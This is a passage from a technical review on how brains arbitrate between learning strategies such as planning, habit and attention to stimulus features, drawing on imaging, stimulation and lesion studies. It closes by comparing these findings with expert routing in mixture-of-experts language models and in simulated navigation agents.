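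However, the attention-gating model always follows the dimension with the larger weight, even if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. A person could also select colour on a random 60% of trials and motion on the other 40%. Wunderlich and colleagues recognise that this would produce choices much like those of someone who integrates. They argue against it because such a person would need to know how certain they can be about which dimension matters, and the scans showed no activity related to that certainty, even with a lenient statistical threshold. But someone who integrates needs the same information to set w. The missing signal therefore counts against both explanations about equally, and most likely the scans were not sensitive enough to detect it.

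The value signal could provide a better test. In the example, colour and direction disagree about which option is better. If the upper option's dots moved right instead of left, they would agree:

| | Colour and direction agree | Colour and direction disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the better option if the person integrates | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Average value of the better option if the person picks one dimension at random | 0.36 | 0.36 |

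A person who picks one dimension sees a value 0.2 or 0.6 away from zero on every trial, whether or not the other dimension agrees. For a person who integrates the two, most of the value cancels when they disagree. Trials on which the dimensions agree therefore don't help distinguish the two strategies, and comparing fits across all trials is less informative than comparing them only on trials with disagreement.

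### The hidden-rule task in the scanner

In a 2010 experiment, Badre and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 people as they learned which buttons to press for 18 pictures. Two neighbouring areas were active early in learning: the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to select movements, and the *pre-premotor* cortex just in front of it. By the end of training, activity in the pre-premotor cortex had declined for the set of pictures without a rule. People with more early activity there were also more likely to discover the rule in the set that had one, but activity in the dorsal premotor cortex showed no such relationship.

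Badre and colleagues concluded that people search from the start for simple and abstract rules at the same time. The decline fits this account, because people would gradually stop looking for an abstract rule that did not exist. But early activity averaged over many trials would look the same if people considered a simple rule on one trial and an abstract rule on the next.

Frank and Badre designed their ten-expert mixture model partly to analyse data closer to the level of individual trials. In a companion paper (2012), they used its estimates of each person's hypotheses to reanalyse the same scans. The results supported their prediction that a circuit connecting the pre-premotor area with the striatum learns from rewards which feature to use as a context for the others. The analysis made better use of the data but added no participants, so it is not a replication.

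The ambiguity of the weights in the simulated circuit also applies to brain imaging. If activity in an area rises with the weight of the hierarchical experts, that activity could reflect either their share in a blend or the probability that a hierarchical hypothesis is in control.

Eichenbaum, Scimeca and D'Esposito (2020), in *Dissociable Neural Systems Support the Learning and Transfer of Hierarchical Control Structure*, used the same kind of model to study how people carry an abstract rule from one problem to the next. Participants learned which of four buttons to press for items that varied in shape, colour and texture. The first block had no rule. In each of the next four, the shape determined whether colour or texture mattered. The shapes, colours and textures were new in every block, so people could reuse the knowledge that shape provides the context but not their old answers.

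Participants seem to have noticed this during the second block with a rule. In the third, they learned more abruptly, and the average number of rules learned per block, out of a possible two, doubled from 0.5 to 1. In the 19 people with usable scans, average activity in the pre-premotor area rose from 1.14 in the first rule block to 2.17 in the second, then fell to 1.16 in the third. Activity in the dorsal premotor cortex did not change reliably. The rise and fall is hard to attribute to practice or tiredness, which would normally push activity in one direction throughout.

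The fitted weights are harder to interpret. Shape was one of three features that could provide the context, and its weight at the start of a block was 0.58 in each of the first two rule blocks and 0.77 in the third. Eichenbaum and colleagues treat these starting weights as what people believed before the first trial. But people had no reason to favour shape before the first rule block, because they had only seen a block without a rule, where its starting weight was 0.30. A plausible explanation is that the fitted starting weight reflects some of what people learned during the block, since it is estimated from all their choices in that block. The increase to 0.77 may therefore partly reflect faster learning instead of a stronger prior belief.

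### One strategy in control, others in reserve

Donoso, Collins and Koechlin (2014), in *Foundations of human reasoning in the prefrontal cortex*, used fMRI and a task like that of Collins and Koechlin to test PROBE, the model in which people monitor several strategies but act on only one. They found signals along two routes through the frontal lobe. Activity along the first, which runs up the brain's midline from the ventromedial to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, reflected the reliability of the strategy in control and the decision whether to keep adjusting it or explore a new one. Activity along the second, which runs from the frontopolar cortex to the side of the frontal lobe, reflected the reliability of two or three alternative strategies and the decision whether to return to one of them or keep exploring. Including the one in control, people therefore appeared to monitor three or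 four strategies, consistent with the limit that Collins and Koechlin had estimated from choices.

Koechlin assigns a more specific role to each area on the midline. The lower part updates the reliability of the current strategy after each outcome. The anterior cingulate cortex, higher up, detects when the strategy becomes more likely wrong than right, and the ventral striatum responds when a newly built strategy becomes more likely right than wrong. In the earlier example, a single missing reward lowered the reliability of strategy A from 0.8 to 0.36. The theory predicts a drop in the signal from the lower part and, because the reliability fell below 0.5, a response in the anterior cingulate. A drop from 0.8 to 0.6 should produce only the drop in signal. This prediction helps distinguish PROBE from a blend, in which 0.5 has no special importance.

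Recordings from electrodes inside the skull, which have much better timing than fMRI, provide some support. In Institut du Cerveau's *Neural mechanisms resolving exploitation-exploration dilemmas in the medial prefrontal cortex* (2020), activity in the lower part of people's medial prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of their current plan and anticipated the outcome of their next action. This confirms the location of the signal with a different method, but it doesn't rule out blending, because a person who blends strategies could also track how reliable the leading one is.

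### Why one study finds blending and another selection

The results of Wunderlich and Donoso seem to conflict, because both support their own account of control with signals from the prefrontal cortex:

| | Wunderlich and colleagues | Donoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people have to choose between | Colour and motion, both known in advance | Sets of responses, which they have to learn |
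| Who controls the choice | Both dimensions, according to their weights | One strategy, while others stay in reserve |
| When control changes | A little after every outcome | When the current strategy is probably wrong |
| Main signals | Blended value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Reliability of the current strategy in the same region, and of its alternatives in the frontopolar cortex |

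On both accounts, people keep track of several possibilities, including ones that are currently unlikely. Koechlin's theory also includes a blend of stored strategies, but only when a person builds a new strategy. The conflict is over whether the less likely possibilities affect ordinary choices.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Wunderlich's participants faced 39 changes in about 294 trials, or one every seven or eight trials, so both dimensions usually remained plausible. In Collins and Koechlin's first experiment, the correct responses stayed the same for 36 to 54 trials. After about 20 trials, one strategy has nearly all the weight, and blending and selection become almost identical. If the leading strategy has a weight of 0.99 and recommends a button with probability 0.9, while another strategy would choose it with probability 0.1, the blend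 chooses it with probability 0.892. Selecting the leading strategy gives 0.9, and no experiment of this size could detect the difference. Wunderlich and colleagues chose rapid changes for this reason.

The tasks also differ in how much effort blending takes. Adding two values for the same two options is easy, but combining several partly learned sets of responses, any of which may be out of date, is harder and offers less benefit. Wunderlich and colleagues themselves suggest that people may attend to one possibility at a time when there are many more than two dimensions.

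The choice of rival models also contributes to the difference in results. Wunderlich's blend outperformed a strict form of selection, but it was not compared with random selection or a rule like PROBE's. PROBE outperformed a blend whose learning method may have put it at a disadvantage. To find out which account is more general, researchers would need to fit the best version of each to data from the same people in both a fast-changing and a slow-changing task.

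Scans have not settled the question because fMRI is too coarse, though this coarseness does not explain why the studies disagree. Wunderlich's scanner took one image of the brain every 2.65 seconds, while participants took about one second to choose. The analysis also smoothed each image over about 8 millimetres, a region that contains many nerve cells. The scanner would record a mixture if someone considered colour for half a second and then motion, or if some cells in the area responded to colour and others to motion. A mixed signal is therefore weak evidence that participants combined colour and motion to make their choice.

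### What else the signals might mean

The reliability of a strategy often rises with the reward a person expects from it, so brain activity that tracks reliability may simply reflect expected reward. In Collins and Koechlin's task, the right button had a 90% chance of reward and a wrong one had a 10% chance. Someone who is 80% sure of a strategy, and otherwise expects it to pick a wrong button, therefore has a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% chance of reward. At 60% certainty, the chance is 58%. The tasks with tokens separate reliability from expected reward better. In the version used by Kim and colleagues, the cash values kept changing, so the same reliability could go with a high or a low payoff.

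Value can also be hard to separate from difficulty. In Wunderlich's task the two options always have opposite values, so the difference between them is proportional to the value of the better one. A larger difference also makes the choice easier, so the ventromedial signal could reflect either the value of the better option or how easy the decision was. This makes it less clear what the area computes, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between integration and attention gating, because both models have the same problem.

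Confidence is an even more general alternative explanation. When one expert is very reliable, people tend to feel sure of their choices and to win more often. This matters for the 2021 proposal that one mechanism serves many domains, because the overlap between the scans of Diaconescu and colleagues and those of Lee and colleagues could reflect either a shared arbitrator or an area that responds to confidence in any task. Eichenbaum and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after every response. Adding such ratings to a task like Lee's would allow a direct test. If the area tracks reliability itself, reliability should still predict its activity among trials with the same rating.

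A signal's location is not enough to identify what it represents, as results for the frontopolar cortex show. Lee and colleagues found that activity there varied with the reliability of planning and habit, and Donoso and colleagues found that it tracked the reliability of strategies a person was not using. In Wunderlich's study, activity there rose when people were less certain which colour or direction was correct. The area could track all three quantities, perhaps in slightly different places. But at least two of these results would also occur if the area became more active whenever people considered alternatives.

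When two quantities in a regression are correlated, it is harder to tell which of them the signal follows. The variance of each estimated effect is multiplied by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, close to the upper limit for the two reliabilities in Kim's study, the factor is only 1.1. At 0.9 it is 5.3, so researchers would need about five times as much data to get the same precision as with uncorrelated quantities. Wunderlich and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing the integrated and attention-gated values separately and comparing the fits. This shows which model fits better, but not whether either is close to the truth.

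The samples are also small, with 16 to 28 people in the imaging studies whose sample sizes are given here. Samples this small can detect a strong signal that nearly everyone shares, but they measure differences between people poorly. For example, Eichenbaum and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between activity in the dorsal premotor cortex and how much people benefited from the shared rule. With 19 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.3 and 0.85, and a method less sensitive to extreme scores gave an estimate of 0.48. Small samples are a particular problem for mixture models because people differ so much in how they combine experts.

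Recordings from nerve cells avoid the slow response of the blood. In rodent studies that Koechlin reviews, activity in the anterior cingulate changed abruptly when the animals changed their behaviour. Venditto and colleagues similarly linked hidden states to orbitofrontal neurons in rats. These results support switching between strategies across stretches of trials, but an animal could still blend several experts within each stretch. Recordings during a task like Wunderlich's could test for blending on trials where colour and direction disagree. In the earlier example, cells that represent the value of the better option should signal about 0.12 on every such trial if the animal blends the two dimensions, and either 0.2 or 0.6 if it follows one at a time.

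## Stimulation, lesions and neural feedback

A brain scan can show that activity in an area rises and falls with an expert's reliability, but not that the area affects choices. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activity or study people and animals with damage to the area. If an area arbitrates between experts, disturbing it should change the experts' weights without impairing each expert's learning.

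### Telling a damaged gate from a damaged expert

A change in the weights is not enough to show that the gate has been affected, because damage to an expert can change them too. Suppose an illness dulls Maria's sense of taste. Her own visits become a poorer guide to the restaurants, so a healthy gate gives more weight to her friend's habits. Someone who looked only at the weights might wrongly conclude that the illness had affected the gate.

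Checking whether the weights still respond to reliability is more informative. If the friend's choices then become erratic, a healthy gate moves some weight back to Maria's own experience, but a damaged gate may not.

| What is damaged | Learning by each expert | Average weights | Response of the weights to reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | Worse for that expert | Shift to the other expert | Normal |
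| The gate | Normal | May shift either way | Weak or absent |
| The step from values to choices | Normal | Normal | Normal, but choices are more random |

Many studies compare separate measures of the influence of planning and habit, which can also mislead. If planning's influence falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while habit's stays at 0.5, planning's share of the total falls from 44% to 29%. But if a gate had moved control from planning to habit, and their weights summed to one, habit's influence should have risen.

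Normal learning is also an imperfect test. In the models of Doya and Cortese, an expert's weight determines how much it learns from each outcome, and in PROBE only the strategy in control learns. If the brain works like this, damage to the gate will also disrupt learning.

### Interrupting the planner

In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) tested 25 people on the two-step task in three sessions several days apart. Before the task, each person received 40 seconds of magnetic pulses, which reduce activity under the coil for at least 20 minutes. The researchers aimed the pulses at the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in one session, at the left in another, and at the top of the head in the remaining session, as a comparison.

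People planned less after stimulation on the right than after the comparison stimulation (p = 0.01). If the test behaves like a simple comparison of each person's two sessions, the average drop was about half the standard deviation of the individual changes. The influence of habit did not change reliably, which fits a weakened planner better than a gate that moved control to habit. Smittenaar and colleagues also favour this interpretation, and suggest that the pulses made the planner's predictions less certain by disrupting part of the planning process, such as the use of knowledge about which choices lead where.

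The evidence that the right side matters more is weak. Stimulation on the left had no reliable overall effect, but its effect did not differ significantly from that of stimulation on the right (p = 0.13). After stimulation on the left, people with better working memory relied more on planning relative to habit (correlation 0.53), so the left side may matter for some people.

The same group then tried to improve planning by passing a weak electric current through the right dorsolateral area. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Smittenaar, Prichard and colleagues (2014) compared real with sham stimulation in a double-blind study of 22 people. They found no effect on planning or habit. They estimated that the study had at least a 60% chance of detecting a true effect, so it could easily have missed one.

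Experiments on animals can time a disruption much more precisely. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) used light to silence the orbitofrontal cortex of nine rats during a two-step task like the one Venditto and colleagues used. Silencing that began when the rat reached the outcome port, where it might get water, reduced planning on the next trial. Silencing between the end of that period and the next choice had no detectable effect. Light also had no effect in four control rats whose cells did not respond to it.

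To find out which part of planning had suffered, Miller and colleagues disrupted a simulated planner in several ways. After each visit, the planner updates the value V of the outcome port:

new V = a × old V + b × reward + (1 − a − b) × average reward

The old value summarises earlier outcomes, so lowering a makes those outcomes count for less. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and the average reward is 0.5. After a win, a port with an old value of 0.8 rises to 0.9, and one with an old value of 0.2 rises to 0.6. If a drops to 0.2, the new values are 0.81 and 0.69. The difference due to earlier outcomes shrinks from 0.30 to 0.12, but the latest win still adds 0.5.

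The rats showed this pattern. Silencing reduced the influence of the second and third most recent outcomes but did not reliably change the influence of the latest one. If silencing had disrupted the choice itself, all three outcomes should have lost influence. Recordings from six other rats support this conclusion. About 36% of the recorded units (single cells or small groups of cells) varied with the value of the outcome port, but only 7% varied with the difference in value between the two choice ports.

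Silencing therefore removed a value the planner needs for learning, but did not affect how values guide choice. The experiment could hardly have shown a shift from planning to habit, because adding reward-based habit to the model did not help explain these rats' behavior. The result still shows why a drop in planning is poor evidence that a gate is damaged.

In *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions Based on Inferred, Not Experienced Outcomes*, Wang, Howard and colleagues (2020) found that magnetic stimulation disrupted people's decisions when they depended on inference but not when they depended on experience. This is what should happen if stimulation impairs a model-based expert and spares a model-free one.

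### Patients with ventromedial damage

In brain scans, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the blended value of options in Wunderlich's study and the reliability of the current strategy in Donoso's. Damage there might therefore impair arbitration. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) tested patients with such damage on two planning tasks.

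The first was Four-in-a-Row, a board game in which each player tries to line up four pieces first. Ten patients with ventromedial damage, eight with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people each played 40 games against a computer. The ventromedial patients' median rating was about 100 points below the other patients'. On the usual rating scale, a player with a 100-point advantage scores about 64% against the weaker one.

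Holton and colleagues fitted a model that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position by features such as three pieces in a row. The ventromedial patients overlooked more of these features than either comparison group. They also looked fewer moves ahead than the other patients, although the difference from healthy people was not reliable (p = 0.07). Their weighting of the features was not significantly worse. The damage therefore seems to have impaired parts of the planner, but the game doesn't measure how people divide control between planning and habit.

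The second task, a version of the two-step task, could have measured this division. Thirty ventromedial patients, 19 other patients and 20 healthy people took part, and the groups did not differ reliably in planning or habit. However, none of the groups showed significant planning in their choices, so there was little planning for the damage to reduce. Participants responded more slowly after rare transitions, which suggests that they knew how the task worked but did not use this knowledge to choose. Their average age was about 60, and older people tend to plan less in this task. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the ventromedial area sets the weights.

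### Rewarding a pattern of brain activity

In the study that adapted Doya's weighting rule, Cortese and colleagues tried to change which description of a task people used. Their 33 participants first learned which of two fruits a cartoon character preferred. The character was red or green, had horizontal or vertical stripes, and faced left or right. Two of these three features determined the preference, and the relevant pair changed between blocks. Participants knew that one feature was irrelevant but not which one. A block ended after 8 to 12 correct answers in a row, or after 80 trials.

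A person can learn a separate answer for each of the eight possible characters. An *abstract* description leaves out one feature, so there are only four answers to learn, but it works reliably only if the person leaves out the right feature. The mixture model had one expert with the full description and three abstract experts, one for each pair of features. It weighted them by their recent squared errors. On average, the correct abstract expert had the largest weight and the full-description expert had the second largest.

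This did not show that people blended the experts, because in many cases a model with only the full description or only the correct abstract one explained their choices more simply. The comparison gives the abstract model an advantage, since it is set to ignore the irrelevant feature from the start of each block. Still, Cortese and colleagues accept that the mixture explains the data comparatively poorly, so they classified each block by the single strategy that fitted it better. The abstract strategy fitted better in 47% of blocks, and was more common later in the session and in blocks that people learned quickly.

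Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the reward people expected and was higher in abstract blocks than in the others. It was also more closely linked to activity in the visual cortex when people expected more reward. Cortese and colleagues proposed that the brain uses value to mark the features that matter. But the scans could not show whether value leads people to an abstract description or whether a good description leads them to expect more reward.

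They therefore invited 22 of the participants back for *neurofeedback*, in which people try to control a display driven by their own brain activity. Participants tried to enlarge a disc and earned more money the larger it became. They did not know that the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one feature of the character, such as a mouth facing right. After two days of training, they did 16 more blocks of the fruit task outside the scanner. The rewarded feature was relevant in half of these blocks.

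The abstract strategy fitted better in 70% of blocks where the rewarded feature was relevant (123 of 176), compared with 51% of blocks where it was irrelevant (90 of 176). The same people did both kinds of block, so practice or motivation cannot easily explain the difference. This is good evidence that linking reward to a visual feature affects which description people use.

It is less clear whether the training changed the gate or an expert. It might have increased the starting weight of every expert that uses the rewarded feature. If so, it should have hurt performance in blocks where that feature was irrelevant, because the correct expert is then the only abstract one that ignores it. People used abstraction slightly less in those blocks than in the later blocks of the first experiment, but the drop was not reliable (p = 0.12). The training might instead have made the feature easier to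 learn about, which would strengthen the experts that use it. Cortese and colleagues leave open whether the training helped people build abstract descriptions or select among them.

### Stimulating the area that tracks reliability

In *Neurostimulation reveals context-dependent arbitration between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, Weissengruber, Lee and colleagues (2019) applied weak electric currents over the suspected arbitrator, a part of the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex that earlier scans had linked to the reliability of both planning and habit. One type of current was meant to excite the area and the other to inhibit it.

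The two currents shifted the balance between planning and habit in opposite directions. This is better evidence of control over that balance than a drop in planning alone, which any disruption or distraction might cause. Stimulation also changed how often the dominant system switched, as a change in the gate's sensitivity would. Both effects depended on whether the task favoured planning or habit at the time.

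An effect on the planner could still produce much of this pattern. If one current improved planning and the other impaired it, a normal gate would shift control in opposite directions, perhaps more so when the task favoured planning. The dominant system could also switch more or less often without any change in the gate. Small fluctuations will rarely reverse a reliability gap of 0.3 in the planner's favour over the habit learner, but will often reverse a gap of 0.05. The results therefore isolate arbitration only if the currents did not change the accuracy of each expert's predictions.

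### Monkeys with damage to the amygdala

Woo and colleagues used a model that can distinguish a weakened expert from a change in the experts' weights. They reanalysed data from 20 monkeys, some with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain and others with damage to the ventral striatum, an area important for learning from reward. On each trial, a monkey looked at one of two images, on the left or right of a screen, to get juice. In one task, the better option was always an image. In the mixed task, the better option was an image in some blocks of 80 trials and a side of the screen in others, and the monkey had to work out which.

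The model has an image expert and a side expert. Leaving out any constant bias towards one side, it predicts each choice as follows:

log odds of choosing the right option = β[ρω × (difference in image values) + (1 − ρ)(1 − ω) × (difference in side values)]

Here ω is the image expert's weight, which can change on every trial. The constant ρ measures the basic strength of the image expert's signal relative to the side expert's, and β measures how closely choices follow the values overall. Damage to an expert can therefore appear as a change in ρ, and damage to the gate as a change in ω's starting value or in how ω changes across trials.

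Weights that changed across trials explained the choices of healthy monkeys better than fixed weights did. The best of the four measures of reliability was the value each expert gave to the chosen option. After each trial, the weight ω moves towards the expert that gave the higher value, and also drifts back towards its starting level. Weights based on the size of the prediction error did less well, beating fixed weights only in the mixed task.

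Value can work better than error for weighting the experts. Suppose the better image is rewarded 80% of the time and the image expert has learned this, while the side expert values both sides at 0.5. After a reward, the absolute errors are 0.2 for the image expert and 0.5 for the side expert, so the image expert looks more reliable. After no reward, they are 0.8 and 0.5, so weight moves to the wrong expert on one trial in five. If the image is rewarded only 60% of the time, this happens on two trials in five. The chosen value favours the image expert whether or not the choice is rewarded.

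This result complicates the 2021 proposal that an expert's control depends on how accurate its predictions have been. Under the winning rule, an expert that wrongly predicts a high reward also gains weight. The mistake cannot last long here because both experts learn from the same rewards, but it could last if the experts learned from different information.

Both kinds of damage impaired performance, but in different conditions. The table gives the estimated drop in how often monkeys chose the better option, compared with healthy monkeys:

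| Damage | Image-only task | Image blocks of the mixed task | Side blocks of the mixed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | 17 points | 11 points | 7 points |
| Ventral striatum | 10 points | 21 points | 4 points (not reliable) |

Damage to the ventral striatum resembled damage to one expert. It lowered ρ and clearly impaired performance only when images mattered. The weights still shifted towards images in image blocks and towards sides in side blocks. Over many sessions of the image-only task, monkeys with ventral striatum damage also came to rely more on images, unlike monkeys with amygdala damage.

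Amygdala damage did not reliably change ρ, but it lowered the image expert's starting weight in the mixed task from 0.37 to 0.18. In healthy monkeys, the weights moved faster towards the expert that suited the block than away from it. Woo and colleagues found no reliable difference between these speeds in the mixed task for monkeys with amygdala damage. This result resembles the effect of a damaged gate more closely than any other in these experiments.

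However, the damage may have changed only the gate's starting point, not how it works. In simulations, a low starting weight was enough to make the two speeds similar. The winning rule evaluates the image expert by the value of the image the monkey chose. Suppose the images have values of 0.8 and 0.2. A monkey that chooses by side gets each image about half the time, so its chosen image has an average value of 0.5, no higher than the side's value. The image expert then gains little weight even though it ranks the images correctly.

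Woo and colleagues conclude that monkeys can arbitrate between the two experts without the amygdala. The model with changing weights still described the monkeys with amygdala damage best. Their choices also followed both experts' values less closely, so the damage affected more than the weights. Silencing the amygdala for a few trials at a time could show whether it matters only at the start of a block, when it might set the initial weights, or also later, when the weights need updating.

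Each group had only three to six monkeys. The same three monkeys with ventral striatum damage did both tasks, but different monkeys with amygdala damage did the mixed task and the image-only task. Differences between individual animals could therefore explain part of the contrast between the two kinds of damage. This problem affects the fitted weights less, because the difference in starting weight appears within the mixed task, but the weights depend on the model being right about how the two experts learn.

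## What the findings suggest for modular AI systems

Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers. In both AI and psychology, the name and basic design go back to Jacobs and colleagues, but the gates now work differently. Most models of human arbitration weight each expert by how accurate or rewarding it has recently been, while the gate in a typical language model does not track this history. Some researchers have therefore built AI systems with gates closer to the human one. Their tests are mostly small simulations, and it is often unclear whether the borrowed idea produced the gain.

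### How a language model routes tokens

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In a mixture layer, a gate called a *router* sends each token to a few small networks, called experts. Under the standard rule, which He and colleagues set out, the router gives every expert a score for the token, called the expert's *affinity*. It keeps the K experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights with a softmax. In the simplest version, the score is a sum of the numbers that represent the token, each multiplied by a number that the router has learned for that expert. Some models also have *shared experts*, which process every token, so the routed experts only have to learn what the shared ones leave out.

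The main purpose of using only some experts at a time is to save computation. Wong (2026), in *Affinity Is Not Enough*, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 8 of 256 routed experts for each token. Using so few experts need not reduce accuracy much. He and colleagues consider experts that each give a constant answer, and a target that changes no faster than its input, which runs from 0 to 1. The best fixed average of the experts can miss the target by 0.5, whereas a router that uses two of eight experts at a time can get within 0.125. This guarantee weakens rapidly as inputs are added. With ten inputs, it improves on a fixed average only if the total number of experts is at least 1,024 times the number in use.

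Routers also need *load balancing*, because a router that keeps choosing the same few experts wastes the others. DeepSeek-V3 adds a bias to each expert's score, and after each training batch it lowers the bias if the expert was overused and raises it otherwise. Suppose three experts have scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55 for a token, and the layer uses two. Without biases, the router picks the first two. A bias of −0.06 on the second expert lowers its score to 0.54, so the router picks the third instead. The bias affects only which experts are picked, and their weights still depend on the original scores, so the first expert's weight is 0.62/(0.62 + 0.55) = 0.53.

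Load balancing therefore depends on how often the router uses an expert, not how well the expert performs. Wong points out that overuse counts against an accurate expert as much as against an inaccurate one. The router does learn from errors during training, so its affinities reflect which experts helped with similar tokens, but these affinities normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

| | Router in a language model | Reliability-based arbitration in people |
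|---|---|---|
| Experts | Many similar networks that specialise during training | A few different ways of learning, such as planning and habit |
| What sets the weights | Learned affinity between the token and each expert | How accurate each expert's recent predictions have been |
| When errors change the weights | During training | After every outcome |
| How many experts contribute | A fixed number, such as 8 of 256 | Disputed: several at once, or one at a time |
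| Pressure to use experts evenly | Yes, from load balancing | None |

### Keeping a running record of reliability

Wong tested a gate that combines affinity with a record of each expert's errors. The record is a running average of squared errors, like the one Cortese and colleagues used for people:

σᵢ² ← 0.95σᵢ² + 0.05 × (latest mean squared error of expert i)

weights = softmax(affinityᵢ / σᵢ²)

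Dividing by σᵢ² amplifies the affinities of experts with small errors, so a negative affinity lowers a reliable expert's weight more than an unreliable one's. Suppose two experts both have an affinity of 0.1, and the values of 1/σ² are 13.5 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The first, more reliable expert gets a weight of 0.79. If both affinities are −0.1, it gets only 0.21. Training can make the gate avoid negative affinities for good experts, but the formula does not prevent them.

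In the main test, four simulated experts estimated an average of some of the input numbers. One expert added little noise to its answers, one added a lot, and two were in between. Halfway through 1,000 training steps, the best and worst experts swapped noise levels. The new gate ranked them correctly within 20 steps and had fully adjusted after about 100. By the end, its error was 0.073, compared with 0.154 for an ordinary gate that used affinity alone. Without a swap, the errors were 0.073 and 0.082, so most of the benefit came from adapting to the change.

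This is the clearest gain from reliability weighting in these systems, but the evidence is thin. Wong gives no spread across repeated runs for this test. The ordinary gate was still learning and had only 500 steps to recover, so the test shows that it adapts more slowly, not that it cannot adapt. The set-up may also have been simpler than the paper describes. As described, each of the two main experts was accurate on one half of the inputs and noisy on the other before the swap, so both should have had 1/σ² values of about 0.9. The recorded values of 13.5 and 0.43 imply that one expert was accurate throughout and the other noisy throughout, which is the easiest case for a gate that keeps one record per expert.

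In another test, the correct expert depended on the next item in a sequence, and all the relevant experts were equally reliable. The reliability record added nothing in this test. The router's accuracy just before the sequence changed type rose from 0.6% to 75% when it was given both a memory of earlier items and a network that predicted the next one. Memory alone raised it to 30%, and the predictor alone did not help.

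However, the change always came after the sixth item, so the memory could act as a clock. The same was true in a small language model that Wong trained on strings of letters that switched from one half of the alphabet to the other after exactly 32 letters. With memory, the model's error at the switch dropped from 6.6 to 4.0 bits. If any of the 13 new letters could come first, a model that knew exactly when to expect the switch would have an error of 3.7 bits, so this model had nearly learned the timing. Real texts do not change topic on a schedule. The routers in large language models also need a separate memory less, because earlier layers have already added information about the preceding text to each token's representation.

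Reliability weighting is also harder to apply inside a language model than in Wong's test, where each expert gave its own answer, so the gate could score it. In a mixture layer, an expert's output is one part of an intermediate result that later layers process, and there is no correct value to compare it with. The idea is easier to use with whole models or agents, whose answers can be checked separately.

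### Combining a planner with a cheaper policy

Robots, like the rats and people in earlier experiments, can either plan each move or follow values learned from past rewards. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, built a simulation in which four agents search for a radio beacon on a grid of 24 by 36 metres. Each agent has a habit learner and a planner that replays remembered moves to improve its values. A third system, based on Pavlovian conditioning, responds directly to cues. It steers agents towards gateways, which tend to improve the radio signal, and away from areas where satellite positioning does not work.

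The agents blend the planner's values with the habit learner's, using weights based on reliability. For each system, the arbitrator counts how many prediction errors have been close to zero:

reliability = n₀(n + 1) / (n − n₀)

weight of planner = planner's reliability / (planner's reliability + habit learner's reliability)

Here n is the total number of errors recorded for a system, and n₀ is the number of those errors that were close to zero. If the planner's error was close to zero 80 times out of 100 and the habit learner's 50 times out of 100, their reliabilities are 404 and 101, so the planner gets a weight of 0.80. Weights proportional to the two success rates would give the planner 0.62.

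Unlike most of the human models, this rule gives old results as much weight as recent ones. Suppose the planner has been nearly right 800 times out of 1,000, and then a wall moves and makes all its later predictions wrong. If the habit learner continues to be right half the time, the planner will have to make 600 errors in a row before the two have equal weight. The rule therefore suits a fixed building better than a disaster area, one of the settings Shan and colleagues have in mind.

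The full system settled on a good strategy fastest, after about 200 of the 1,200 training rounds, averaged over 40 simulations. It outperformed versions without cues, without planning or without either. However, none of these versions blended planning and habit with a fixed weight, so the gain could come from having several systems rather than from the arbitration between them. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with 60 simulations, found the same advantage for the full system but also lacked a fixed-weight version. It left more sophisticated arbitration to future work.

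The cues also gave the agents useful knowledge, because the designers had decided in advance which features were good or bad. The planner ended up with less weight when the agents had cues. Shan and colleagues explain that the cues kept agents out of risky areas, which made rewards more predictable and the habit learner more reliable. An engineer who improves one module in such a system should therefore expect control to shift towards it, even if the other modules work as well as before.

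Predictive accuracy is again an imperfect guide to which system an agent should follow, because the agent can learn to predict its next position long before it knows which positions are worth reaching.

### Charging for complexity

The 2021 proposal also claims that when two experts predict equally well, the simpler one should have more control. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) turned a related idea into a training method in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*. The *minimum description length* principle favours the explanation that takes the least information to write down, including any exceptions to it. For example, "turn left at every junction except the third" is shorter than a list of all twenty turns.

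Their agent has two networks with the same structure and the same inputs. The *default* network suggests an action, and the *control* network can accept or override it. Training maximises:

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default + deviation of control from the default)

The constant λ sets the size of the agent's penalty for complexity. Training adds noise to the default network in a way that penalises complicated behaviour. The deviation is the extra information needed to describe the control network's choices to someone who already knows the default, so it is zero when the two networks agree. If the default chooses left with probability 0.9 and the control network does so with probability 0.1, the deviation is 2.5 bits. With λ at 0.1, overriding the default is then worthwhile only if it brings at least 0.25 more reward.

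After training on related tasks, the agent learned a new one faster than an agent with the same structure but no penalty for complexity, in both navigation and movement control. This makes sense because the default network keeps what the earlier tasks had in common, and the control network has to learn only the differences. Language models with shared experts divide the work in a similar way.

Moskovitz and colleagues built their agent with a control network and a default network, but the networks' different roles emerged from training. In one task, a cue showed which of two places was the goal, and one place was the goal more often. When the researchers disabled the control network, the agent always went to the more common goal. The default network still received the cue but had learned to ignore it. The agent also came to prefer tasks in which the two networks seldom disagreed, much as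 people tend to avoid effort.

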